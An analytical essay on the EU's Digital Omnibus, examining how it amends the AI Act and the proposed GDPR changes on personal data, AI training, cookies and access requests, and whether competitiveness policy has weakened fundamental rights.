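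Rights rules can also benefit companies. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Aridor and others in which the average value of data for advertising rose after the GDPR, and one by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid in which a large telecoms company targeted its customers more effectively. This may be because people who agree to share their data are more interested in what a company offers. Trust could also help by making customers more willing to give accurate information, but its effect is difficult to separate from everything else that affects a company's reputation.

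Other studies asked the people who did the work. Senior managers interviewed for *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021) complained about costs and bureaucracy, but also credited the GDPR with better security and more up-to-date customer databases. Workers surveyed for *GDPR: Is it worth it?* (2024), who had seen their employers introduce the law, thought on the whole that it was good for both privacy and their company. These studies show support among people who experienced the burden directly, although those who have spent months on a task may be reluctant to call it pointless. Neither study gives a value for the benefits that could be compared with €18.1 billion.

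A legislator who relies only on numbers will tend to see rights protection as a loss, because its costs are expressed as percentages while most of its benefits are not.

### How the Commission estimated its savings

The Commission's case for the Digital Omnibus has the same imbalance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) presents Draghi's report as background to the package, including his warning about unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission expected its proposals to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

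The Commission calculates administrative burdens with the Standard Cost Model. It multiplies the estimated time a task takes by the hourly cost of the staff who do it, the number of organisations affected and the number of times each one repeats the task in a year. If the law stops requiring a record on which 100,000 companies each spend ten hours a year, at €40 an hour, the saving is €40 million a year. The Commission then adds any money that companies no longer spend on outside advice.

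This method works reasonably well for forms and reports, but the result depends heavily on the assumed number of hours and companies. Draghi's report criticises the Commission's wider methodology for accepting different discount rates, price years and appraisal periods, which makes its estimates hard to add together. It also notes that the Parliament and the Council have no method for measuring the effects of their amendments. The €5 billion estimate therefore covers what the Commission proposed, and the legislators have since changed the part on AI.

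The calculation also leaves out the purpose of a task. Abolishing a requirement to keep a record counts only as a saving, even if the record would have helped an authority discover that a company was misusing data. This omission matters little when companies were reporting the same fact twice, but more when the law no longer requires them to find something out.

The estimated savings of €5 billion over several years may be worth having. But even if the estimate is right, they can do little to meet Europe's investment needs, which Draghi, in his 2025 speech, put at nearly €1,200 billion a year.

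### Bradford's explanation

If the costs of regulation are this modest, something else must explain most of Europe's lag. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) argues that stricter digital rules do not inevitably hold back technology. She attributes the success of American companies to more foundational features of the US legal and technological system, which she says the EU has not managed to reproduce.

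Four differences carry most of her argument:

- European capital markets are less developed, so a growing company has more trouble raising money at home.
- The single market is still fragmented, and a company that expands from Belgium to Poland meets new rules on matters such as tax and company law.
- Insolvency law in many European countries treats failed entrepreneurs more harshly, which discourages people from taking risks.
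- The United States has been better at attracting talented people from abroad, many of whom went on to found or build its technology companies.

Draghi's own evidence supports much of this. His figures on venture capital and departing start-ups fit her account of weak capital markets and fragmentation, and he partly attributes the shortage of venture capital to fragmentation. De Streel and Meyers also warn that regulatory reform alone is not enough because it does not address the underlying causes. The think tank ECIPE, which usually favours freer markets, argues that fixing the GDPR and the AI Act "misses the bigger picture" and that barriers to services within the single market matter more.

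The timing also supports Bradford's argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets years before the GDPR applied in 2018. Although the 1995 directive could have held European companies back earlier, American companies built very large businesses in Europe while it was in force. Their main advantage was a large home market with fewer restrictions, where they could grow first and then pay for compliance out of their profits.

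The studies of the GDPR do not refute Bradford, because a law can add to a company's costs without being the reason that Europe has no equivalent of Google. Demirer and colleagues, for example, measured how European companies changed after 2018 relative to American ones. That comparison cancels out differences in capital markets or insolvency law that existed both before and after. Bradford is trying to explain something else, which is why the gap between European and American companies was so large to begin with.

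The studies do weaken the stronger claim her title suggests, that the choice between regulation and innovation is false. Some European companies, particularly small software companies, faced a trade-off. Her four causes may have made it worse, since a start-up that already struggles to raise money has less to spend on lawyers. For AI the question is still open. Draghi noted that American developers produced 40 large foundation models in 2024 and European developers only three. The AI Act's rules for such models did not yet apply that year, so they cannot have been a direct cause, though companies could already anticipate them. The GDPR did apply, but nobody has measured how much its uncertain rules on training data contributed to the gap.

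On present evidence, weakening the GDPR would bring a modest gain, mostly for companies that depend heavily on data, and would leave the main causes of Europe's lag in place. Removing the differences in how countries apply it looks better, because companies would save money and people would keep their rights. But governments would have to give up some control over data protection, which they declined to do in 2023.

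## What the Digital Omnibus changes in the AI Act and the GDPR

Some provisions of the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 remove duplicated work, and others reduce companies' obligations to the people whose data or lives they affect. The proposal amending the AI Act is already law. The proposal amending the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several other data laws is still under negotiation, so it is not yet binding.

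The EDPB and the EDPS issued joint opinions on the AI proposal in January 2026 and on the data proposal in February. The opinions carry weight with legislators but do not bind them.

### The adopted half: what the legislators kept, cut and added

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The Parliament's two lead committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the law took effect on 27 July.

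| | Before | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Once standards and guidance were ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Once standards and guidance were ready, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Only providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Other AI companies too, under a looser test | Other AI companies too, if strictly necessary |
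| AI literacy | Companies must train their staff | Governments and the Commission encourage training instead | Companies keep a revised duty |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required |
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Sole supervisor of more systems | Sole supervisor of more systems, with exceptions |
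| Sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |
| AI in machinery | Full high-risk rules | No transfer to a lighter regime | Fewer AI Act duties |

### Later dates for high-risk AI

The Commission proposed flexible start dates. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring software, would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and the rules for products twelve months after, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, as MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* reports, and the final law has them. Listed uses get 16 months more than under the original Act, and products get 12 more.

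The original Act already had an exemption for older systems, and the delay lets many more of them qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a listed system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it later. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore leave it unchanged and never assess it under these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no final deadline.

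EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the EU reopened the law before its main safeguards had applied. It fears that powerful companies have learned to wait until a rule is about to take effect and then call it too difficult.

The legislators reply in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) that the late arrival of standards, national authorities and inspection bodies made compliance a heavier burden than expected. They add that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection.

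The first point justifies some delay, because a small provider without a standard would have had to guess how much testing was enough. The second holds for the content of the requirements but not for the period before they apply. An applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 still has her claims under the GDPR and discrimination law, but the provider will not have had to check the tool for her protection. Fixed dates are still better for her than the Commission's version, because a late standard can no longer delay the requirements. Only a new law could do that, though the legislators passed this one in eight months.

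Companies that offered AI image, audio, video or text generators before August 2026 got a shorter extension. They had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a machine-readable way, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

### Sensitive data to correct bias

The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, and requiring that the use be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The legislators accepted the extension but kept the strict necessity requirement.

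The safeguards are largely unchanged. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* record that the EDPB and the EDPS had called for strict limits on this use.

Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of the European Parliament and one of the lead negotiators on the data proposal, questioned the principle of such an exception at a hearing described in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. She objected that it treats AI as if it needed fewer safeguards than other uses of data, and so ends the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. A Commission official replied that the change only allows for the possibility that personal data will be used in training a model. That doesn't really answer her objection, which was about why AI should get an exception that a paper-based hiring process does not.

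A better answer is that an AI system can repeat the same unfair pattern across thousands of decisions, and nobody can see the pattern without the data. But the amendment only permits companies to look for bias and, as Orrick notes, does not require them to. Outside the high-risk category, people bear the risk that another copy of their health or ethnicity data will leak, while any benefit to them depends on a company choosing to look for bias.

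### AI literacy and registration

Since February 2025, the AI Act has required providers and deployers to do what they can to ensure their staff know enough about AI. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training. Small firms would have gained most, because the Act does not define how much knowledge is enough, and a small firm such as a bakery that uses one hiring tool has no training department.

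The EDPB and the EDPS answered that public encouragement should add to companies' own responsibility, not replace it. This is a good argument because the Act relies on employees to notice when a system goes wrong. EDRi counts the final change among the ways the law weakened the Act. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, finds that they rolled back nothing already in force, which means companies still have some kind of literacy duty.

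The Commission lost more clearly on registration. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules has to enter it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed requiring only the provider's internal record, but the legislators kept the registration duty. The proposal would have saved providers a fairly small task but hidden every such decision from researchers, journalists and competitors. The two data protection bodies had warned that it would also tempt providers to claim the exemption too freely.

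### A larger role for the AI Office

The AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and over AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. For example, the AI Office would supervise the ranking tool of the professional network with 60 million users, instead of a national authority doing so.

According to Orrick, the Office's new powers for this role include inspecting on site and remotely, receiving reports of serious incidents, and taking responsibility for conformity assessments of the systems it supervises. It can also recover its costs from a company when it establishes a breach.

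Large technology companies gain a single supervisor, which may also benefit users because few national authorities could examine a system like ChatGPT on their own. But the change shifts more power to the Commission, which is less independent than national regulators and also promotes the AI industry. The legislators accepted the Commission's proposal to centralise supervision, with exceptions. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that national authorities remain in charge in those cases. The exceptions limit how far the objection applies, but they do not make the Commission's AI Office any more independent.

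### The new bans

The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibitions. In March 2026, the Parliament added to its position a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. The final law includes that ban and another on child sexual abuse material.

General image generators fall under the bans only if the prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The ban on abuse material allows for a defence of acting lawfully under national law.

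These provisions most benefit people whose photographs circulate online. They protect them earlier than the DSA, which helps only once someone has posted the generated image. Developers of general tools can fairly object that "reasonable" is vague when a breach can cost 7% of turnover. But a precise list of filters would be out of date within months, and a duty to prevent every misuse would amount to a ban on image generators. The provisions also make it harder to describe the package as pure deregulation, although the legislators added them, not the Commission.

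### Machinery and smaller changes

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act and an aviation safety law, and the final version also amends the Machinery Regulation (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). AI in machinery now comes mainly under machinery law, and fewer AI Act duties apply to it. The Commission can exempt other products from parts of the AI Act where sector rules already contain equivalent requirements.

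Under the Digital Omnibus, machine builders avoid having to prove the same thing twice. EDRi worries that some systems will escape safeguards that apply to AI generally. Whether they do depends largely on what the Commission accepts as equivalent protection. Machinery rules have long covered physical injuries such as crushed fingers, but not the risks of a warehouse robot that also monitors how fast each worker moves.

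The law also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies with fewer than 750 employees get some of the relief previously meant for small firms, such as simpler documentation and lower caps on fines.

### The pending half: when is data personal?

The GDPR protects only data about an identifiable person, so data outside that definition gets none of its protection. The regulation leaves open whether a person counts as identifiable only if the holder of the data can identify them, or if anyone could.

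The question matters most for pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and somebody keeps the key. The Court of Justice considered it in its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had handled the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, which wiped out the bank's shareholders. It later invited shareholders and creditors to argue for compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

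The Court made three findings:

- A comment that expresses someone's opinion relates to that person, so the first half of the definition was met.
- Coded data is not personal for everyone in all circumstances. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands.
- The SRB could identify the authors when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whatever Deloitte could or couldn't do.

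The Commission presented its new definition as codifying this case law. Information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient might be able to. A new Article 41a would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain companies.

The first part follows the judgment, but the rest goes further. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (C-319/22), a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that data can be personal indirectly for a company that passes it to someone able to identify the person. *EDPS v SRB* builds on that reasoning. A data broker might, for example, hold the movements of a million phones without the owners' names and sell them to a company that can match phones to people. The broker is probably handling personal data under the Court's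 approach, but under the Commission's text it could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it and that the owners therefore have no GDPR rights against it.

The EDPB and the EDPS reached the same conclusion. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they said in their opinion that the change would narrow the concept more than the case law does and might lead companies to look for loopholes. They also rejected Article 41a. EDRi adds in a March 2026 position paper that the GDPR would cover the same dataset for one company but not for another, which would fragment the regulation "at the very first step".

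Supporters of the change think the Council has wasted an opportunity. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the German law firm Noerr, defends the Commission's approach as right in principle, because the test should be whether the particular company can identify anyone. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) regrets the loss of Article 41a in particular. It argues that data protection authorities resist any real limit on what counts as personal data, so another body should interpret the term.

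The Council removed both changes in February and has kept them out. The mandate it agreed on 21 October 2026 leaves the definition unchanged and adds provisions on pseudonymisation. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes an earlier version of these provisions. In that version, the EDPB would have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people, and independent authorities would remain responsible for the criteria.

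Companies lose less from this than Noerr suggests. *EDPS v SRB* remains the law, so a hospital's research partner that cannot identify patients can already rely on it. The partner lacks a reliable way to know whether it meets that condition, but an EDPB opinion could provide one without excluding the data broker's customers from protection.

### Legitimate interest as a ground for AI training

Developers already rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, and the EDPB has accepted this in principle since December 2024. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR to confirm that legitimate interest can be a basis for developing and operating AI. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that a company would still have to show necessity, use as little data as possible and be transparent. People would also get an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than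 the GDPR's general right to object.

Even if the article changes little, it would better protect developers against a court or authority that takes a stricter view, and investors against the risk that a finished model was trained unlawfully. The two data protection bodies could accept the idea if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

National governments were harder to persuade. In its April note, the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, proposed deleting the article. It argued that the article would add no legal certainty, since authorities had already confirmed the point, and that the GDPR applies to every technology equally and shouldn't single one out. It also argued that naming one legal ground in the text might suggest that it ranks above the others, although each company is responsible for choosing the right one, and that the right to object might be hard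 to honour once a model has been trained on the data.

Six months later the Council put the article back. The October mandate contains a new Article 88 bis, under which companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the right to object remains and that the Commission would have to examine whether the conditions are proportionate for smaller companies.

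The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the result "digital expropriation" and a massive loophole. EDRi warns, more precisely, that a case-by-case balancing test could turn into a broad permission. A court can still refuse to let a company train on, say, private messages, as long as the company must show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. But the article would make a refusal less likely, because a judge who reads that legislators approved of AI training in general will tend to need a stronger reason to forbid it in a particular case.

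The presidency's objections from April still apply. The last is the most serious, because a right to object does little for a person who learns of the training afterwards or not at all.

### Sensitive data in AI training

A developer that collects millions of web pages will pick up posts about illnesses, faith and sexuality without looking for them. Legitimate interest does not lift the prohibition in Article 9 on processing such data. After the Cologne ruling and *Russmedia*, it is unclear whether a developer may wait for complaints before acting.

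The Commission proposed a new exception in Article 9(2)(k). A developer would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from other people.

The exception would greatly reduce developers' legal risk in large-scale training, but people whose posts mention their health could no longer rely on the original prohibition. The EDPB and the EDPS asked for more clarity about the exception's scope. Latvia objected in written comments (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026) that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality and may fragment the law.

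The Council's April text narrows the exception to "incidental and residual" data, meaning data that a company did not set out to use but could not entirely avoid. The October mandate adds safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The mandate also lets companies use biometric data to verify someone's identity, which the two data protection bodies had supported.

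With these limits, the exception is defensible. No filter can remove every sensitive remark from a billion pages, and a prohibition that nobody can obey protects people badly. The word "operation" is more troubling, because users routinely type their symptoms into chatbots, and a company that knows this can hardly call the data incidental. Legislators should settle whether such data counts as incidental before the exception becomes law, so that the question is not left to the courts.

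### Access requests

At present, a company can refuse a person's request for a copy of their data, or charge a fee for it, only if it shows that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive, for example because the person keeps repeating it.

The Commission's text would also let companies refuse a request when someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". To treat a request as excessive, a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that it was. The recitals give examples that few people would defend, such as provoking a refusal to demand compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in exchange for money. Small companies that receive such requests would benefit.

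The reference to purposes other than data protection is the problem. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a patient wanted her dental records to sue her dentist. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a free first copy even though her purpose was unrelated to data protection. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers also used access requests to defend their rights at work, and cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

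The Commission could reply that its text protects the patient and the drivers because it requires abuse as well as another purpose. That may be true, but the company decides first, and an employer in a dispute has an incentive to find abuse. The EDPB and the EDPS therefore wanted the test to depend on an intention to abuse the right. The Council's April text follows that approach, which would cover the blackmailer but not the patient. It also applies the test to requests people make to data protection authorities, which the Commission had not proposed.

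### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR allows software alone to make a serious decision if the decision is necessary for a contract or if another exception applies. Lawyers disagree about whether software can be "necessary" for a decision that a bank clerk could also make.

The Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. It also stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would benefit online lenders and insurers. EDRi fears that the changes would make it easier to justify automating high-stakes decisions. People could still demand human review.

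The EDPB and the EDPS wanted to keep the prohibition in principle. The Council's April text keeps it, but puts the Commission's point about contracts into a recital. The presidency's note describes this as preserving a rights-based provision, which is accurate about the structure. The practical effect may still be close to what the Commission wanted, because courts read articles in the light of their recitals, although they can depart from a recital more easily than from an article.

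### Cookies

Cookie banners come from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. The Commission wanted to move the rule into the GDPR wherever personal data is involved and add exceptions for low-risk purposes, such as counting a site's own visitors. A site would have to wait six months after a refusal before asking again. Most importantly, people could set their choice once in their browser, and all websites except those of media companies would have to respect it.

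The browser setting was the part of the package that civil society groups liked. It would have spared users thousands of clicks and made refusal as easy as consent. Rudl reports that Germany and France opposed it because they feared for the European economy. Publishers and advertisers rely on people's consent to tracking, and a single setting would probably make people much less likely to give it. The Council's April text still included the browser signals, but the October mandate does not.

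What remains is more modest:

- The rule stays in the ePrivacy Directive.
- Websites would need no consent for providing a service, measuring their audience or keeping a device secure. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, adds two advertising purposes. One is measuring contextual advertisements, which depend on the page and not on the reader. The other is limiting how often someone sees the same advertisement.
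- After a user accepts or refuses, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany thought three months enough.

The EDPB and the EDPS support limited new exceptions and incentives for contextual advertising, so they agree with part of this. EDRi objects that companies would ask for permission less often because they would need it less often, not because refusing had become easier. It also points out that the Council dropped the signals for lack of an impact assessment but accepted changes in companies' favour that also lacked one.

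The Council's version also does less for market-building, because keeping the rule in a directive would, as the April note acknowledges, affect harmonised enforcement. The Commission's uniform rule would have been better for websites that operate across Europe and for their readers.

### Changes with wider support

Some of the proposed changes would save work and do little harm to anyone's rights. Companies now have 72 hours to report a data breach to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to pose a risk. Under the Commission's text, they would have 96 hours and would report only breaches likely to pose a high risk. The proposal would also introduce common templates and lists for data protection impact assessments, and a single definition of scientific research. The EDPB and the EDPS support these changes, apart from some details.

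The Commission also wanted a single European portal where companies could report a security incident once to satisfy every law that requires a report. White reports that the Council prefers national portals. That would let governments keep their own systems, but it would also keep some of the red tape they complain about.

### Four positions on the GDPR

The Parliament has not agreed a position, so the last column shows what its committees had drafted by June 2026. The Council column uses the April text for access requests and automated decisions.

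| | Commission | EDPB and EDPS | Council | Parliament's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Keep the current definition | Current definition, with new rules on pseudonymisation | Not settled |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New article confirming it | Acceptable with safeguards | New article confirming it, with a right to object | Not settled |
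| Sensitive data in AI | New exception with conditions | Clarify the scope | Exception with further safeguards | Not settled |
| Access requests | Refusal for abuse with other purposes | Refusal only for intended abuse | Refusal for intended abuse | Existing safeguards largely kept |
| Automated decisions | List of permitted cases; easier contract exception | Keep the prohibition in principle | Prohibition kept; contract point in a recital | Existing safeguards largely kept |
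| Cookies | Rule in the GDPR; browser signals; six-month wait | Limited new exceptions | Rule in the directive; more exceptions; four-month wait; no duty on browsers | Stronger protection against tracking |

The Parliament's entries come from MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) and Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). Tar saw an earlier draft in which the civil liberties committee proposed deleting several of the Commission's changes. The committee's joint draft with the industry committee leaves some subjects open because the political groups disagree about them.

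### Where the talks stand

The Council nearly agreed its position in June 2026. Germany and seven other countries, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, then asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from the Czech technology association AAVIT. AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the pause. Some of those who wanted to wait thought the text did too little for business, a complaint technology companies had already made in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*.

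Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and obtained an agreement on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. Since April, the Council had moved towards industry by restoring the article on AI training and dropping the browser signals, but it had not changed its position on the definition of personal data.

The Parliament is much further from agreement. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps were still far apart in early October. Later that month, the Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027.

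That date now looks doubtful. On 7 December Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, its largest group. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, wants the package to go further and is so far the only source for the pause. The report is plausible given the disagreements in October, but it doesn't indicate how long the pause will last.

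Trilogues cannot start until the Parliament has a position. Trilogues on the AI part took about six weeks, with the August deadline for high-risk systems approaching. The data part has no such deadline, and if the institutions never agree, the GDPR stays as it is.

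## Whether competitiveness policy has set rights aside

The Digital Omnibus is part of a wider programme to make the European economy more competitive, and critics think that programme has pushed rights aside. The political sociologist Antoine Vauchez (2026) makes the strongest version of this criticism in *Omnibus to Nowhere*. He argues that the Commission has turned the omnibus, once a device for tidying up existing laws, into a way of rewriting them in favour of business, in fields from chemicals and farming to AI. He fears that the EU will lose its capacity to act as a public authority and become only a single market, which on the two-pillar reading would leave market-building without rights protection.

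A charge this broad is hard to test, but it depends on four narrower claims:

- The Commission has dropped fundamental rights from its stated aims.
- It has withdrawn proposals that would have strengthened rights.
- It has rewritten laws without the scrutiny that its own rules require.
- It has listened to industry more than to the people whose rights are at stake.

### From the digital strategy to the Competitiveness Compass

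The programme began with the political guidelines that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set out in July 2024 for her second term. Draghi's report followed in September, and in January 2025 the Commission turned much of his diagnosis into a plan, the Competitiveness Compass. The Commission wants to cut companies' administrative burdens by 25%, a saving of €37.5 billion. Vauchez objects that nobody has shown how deregulation would produce growth.

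According to the European Commission's policy paper *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), ten omnibus packages and other simplification proposals from 2025 should save companies and administrations at least €15 billion a year if the legislators adopt them. More than half of the Commission's legislative initiatives for 2026 are also meant to make EU law lighter or clearer.

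The Commission's stated aims have changed. Its February 2020 digital strategy, *Shaping Europe's Digital Future*, had three: technology that works for people, a fair and competitive economy, and an open, democratic and sustainable society. Under the third, the Commission promised a digital transformation that "respects our fundamental rights". The Compass's three main aims are to close the innovation gap with the United States and China, to combine decarbonisation with competitiveness, and to make Europe more secure and less dependent on others. Social fairness appears among the supporting measures, but none of the main aims mentions fundamental rights.

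The One Europe, One Market roadmap followed in 2026 and has the single market in its title. In its April paper, written partly to support the roadmap, the Commission does say that it has taken steps to strengthen "citizens' rights and fundamental freedoms". That phrase is ambiguous, because EU lawyers also use "fundamental freedoms" for the free movement of goods, services, people and capital. The paper's description of future impact assessments lists economic, social and environmental effects but does not list effects on rights separately. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) also describes the goals that simplification should leave intact as economic, social and environmental.

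The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the 2020 text was a digital strategy and the Compass is an economic plan, which readers would not expect to open with the Charter. The declaration on digital rights that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council signed in December 2022 also still stands. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a legal commentary, reports that the Commission insisted in its explanation of the Digital Omnibus that personal data and fundamental rights would remain protected.

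The first claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. In 2020 respect for rights was one of the Commission's aims, but now it is mostly a limit on how the Commission pursues other aims. If enforced, a limit can protect people just as well as an aim can, but it gives the Commission no reason to propose new protection.

### Two withdrawn proposals

In February 2025, two weeks after the Compass, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposals for an AI Liability Directive and an ePrivacy Regulation. It formally withdrew both later that year.

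The AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Claimants usually have to prove that a company was at fault, that they suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. The last of these is very difficult to prove when nobody outside the company can see how the software works. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant then proved that the company had breached a relevant duty, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it.

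This would have greatly helped a job applicant who suspected that biased software had rejected her, since the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, has similar rules on evidence and covers software. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone.

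The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue. The forecast may have been right, since governments had shown little enthusiasm, but the Commission withdrew the text before it could be tested.

The ePrivacy Regulation is much weaker evidence that competitiveness policy has set rights aside. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 to replace the directive behind cookie banners, and the Council took four years to agree a position. Talks with the Parliament then stalled long before the Commission published the Compass. The old directive remains in force, and since December 2020 its rules on confidential communications have also covered messaging services such as WhatsApp. Privacy groups did lose something, because the talks on cookies now start from the Digital Omnibus, which relaxes the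 rules, instead of a text meant to strengthen them.

The Commission did withdraw both proposals, then, but only the loss of the AI Liability Directive says much about its new priorities.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission's own Better Regulation guidelines for preparing laws normally require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and there is more than one way to reach its goal. Officials compare the options and estimate their economic, social and environmental effects. They also hold a public consultation.

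*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full assessment. The Commission instead published a shorter staff document and presented the changes as technical. That description fits a common template for reporting data breaches, but not the whole package. In a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) distinguish the package's administrative simplification from its "more substantive recalibration of safeguards". A full assessment would have been most useful for the recalibration. For instance, it would have required officials to consider how many people might lose the GDPR's protection if the definition of personal data were narrowed, and how that would affect them.

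Critics often support this complaint with a ruling against the Commission by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, but her inquiries concerned other laws. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), she found maladministration, meaning that the Commission had failed to follow good administrative practice.

| Proposal | Why the Commission considered it urgent | Problems in its preparation |
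|---|---|---|
| Omnibus I, on companies' sustainability duties (February 2025) | Weak competitiveness, and reporting duties about to apply | An email without reasons was the only record of the decision to skip the assessment; departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment |
| Changes to farm policy (March 2024) | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | No written record; the Commission consulted only the main farming organisations; it published its evidence seven months after the law had passed |
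| Two proposals on migrant smuggling (November 2023) | Rising migration and Europol's operational needs | No written record; for one of the two proposals, no explanation for the missing assessment |

The Commission replied that its Better Regulation rules are not legally binding and allow exceptions for urgent cases. It also argued that it had enough evidence, and noted that the legislators had adopted the farm changes within two months, without substantial amendments. Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast. But she answered that an institution that publishes rules for itself limits its own discretion and needs good reasons to depart from them. She also observed that urgency and priority are "not synonymous". On the Commission's reading, its leaders could make any proposal urgent by deciding that it was.

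She issued her recommendation on 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission published the Digital Omnibus. Nobody has made an official finding of maladministration about that package. Her reasoning does not automatically apply to the package either, because her reasoning concerned urgency, while the Commission defended the Digital Omnibus mainly as a set of technical changes.

The Commission has since announced new rules. In the April paper, it admits that it used urgency procedures for several simplification proposals and promises more impact assessments and better records. It also lists four signs of urgency, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the three cases in June. In it, Anjinho called the Commission's reply constructive overall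 but found the "political context" criterion too vague. She still saw a risk that urgent law-making could become the norm.

Another part of the April paper may matter more for digital rights. The Commission plans to scrutinise "targeted initiatives" less closely, meaning those that do not significantly alter an existing law's objectives and aim to make it work more efficiently. Narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data would leave its objectives unchanged, so the Commission could call that change "targeted" despite the serious loss of protection. Anjinho thought the details were too unclear to judge.

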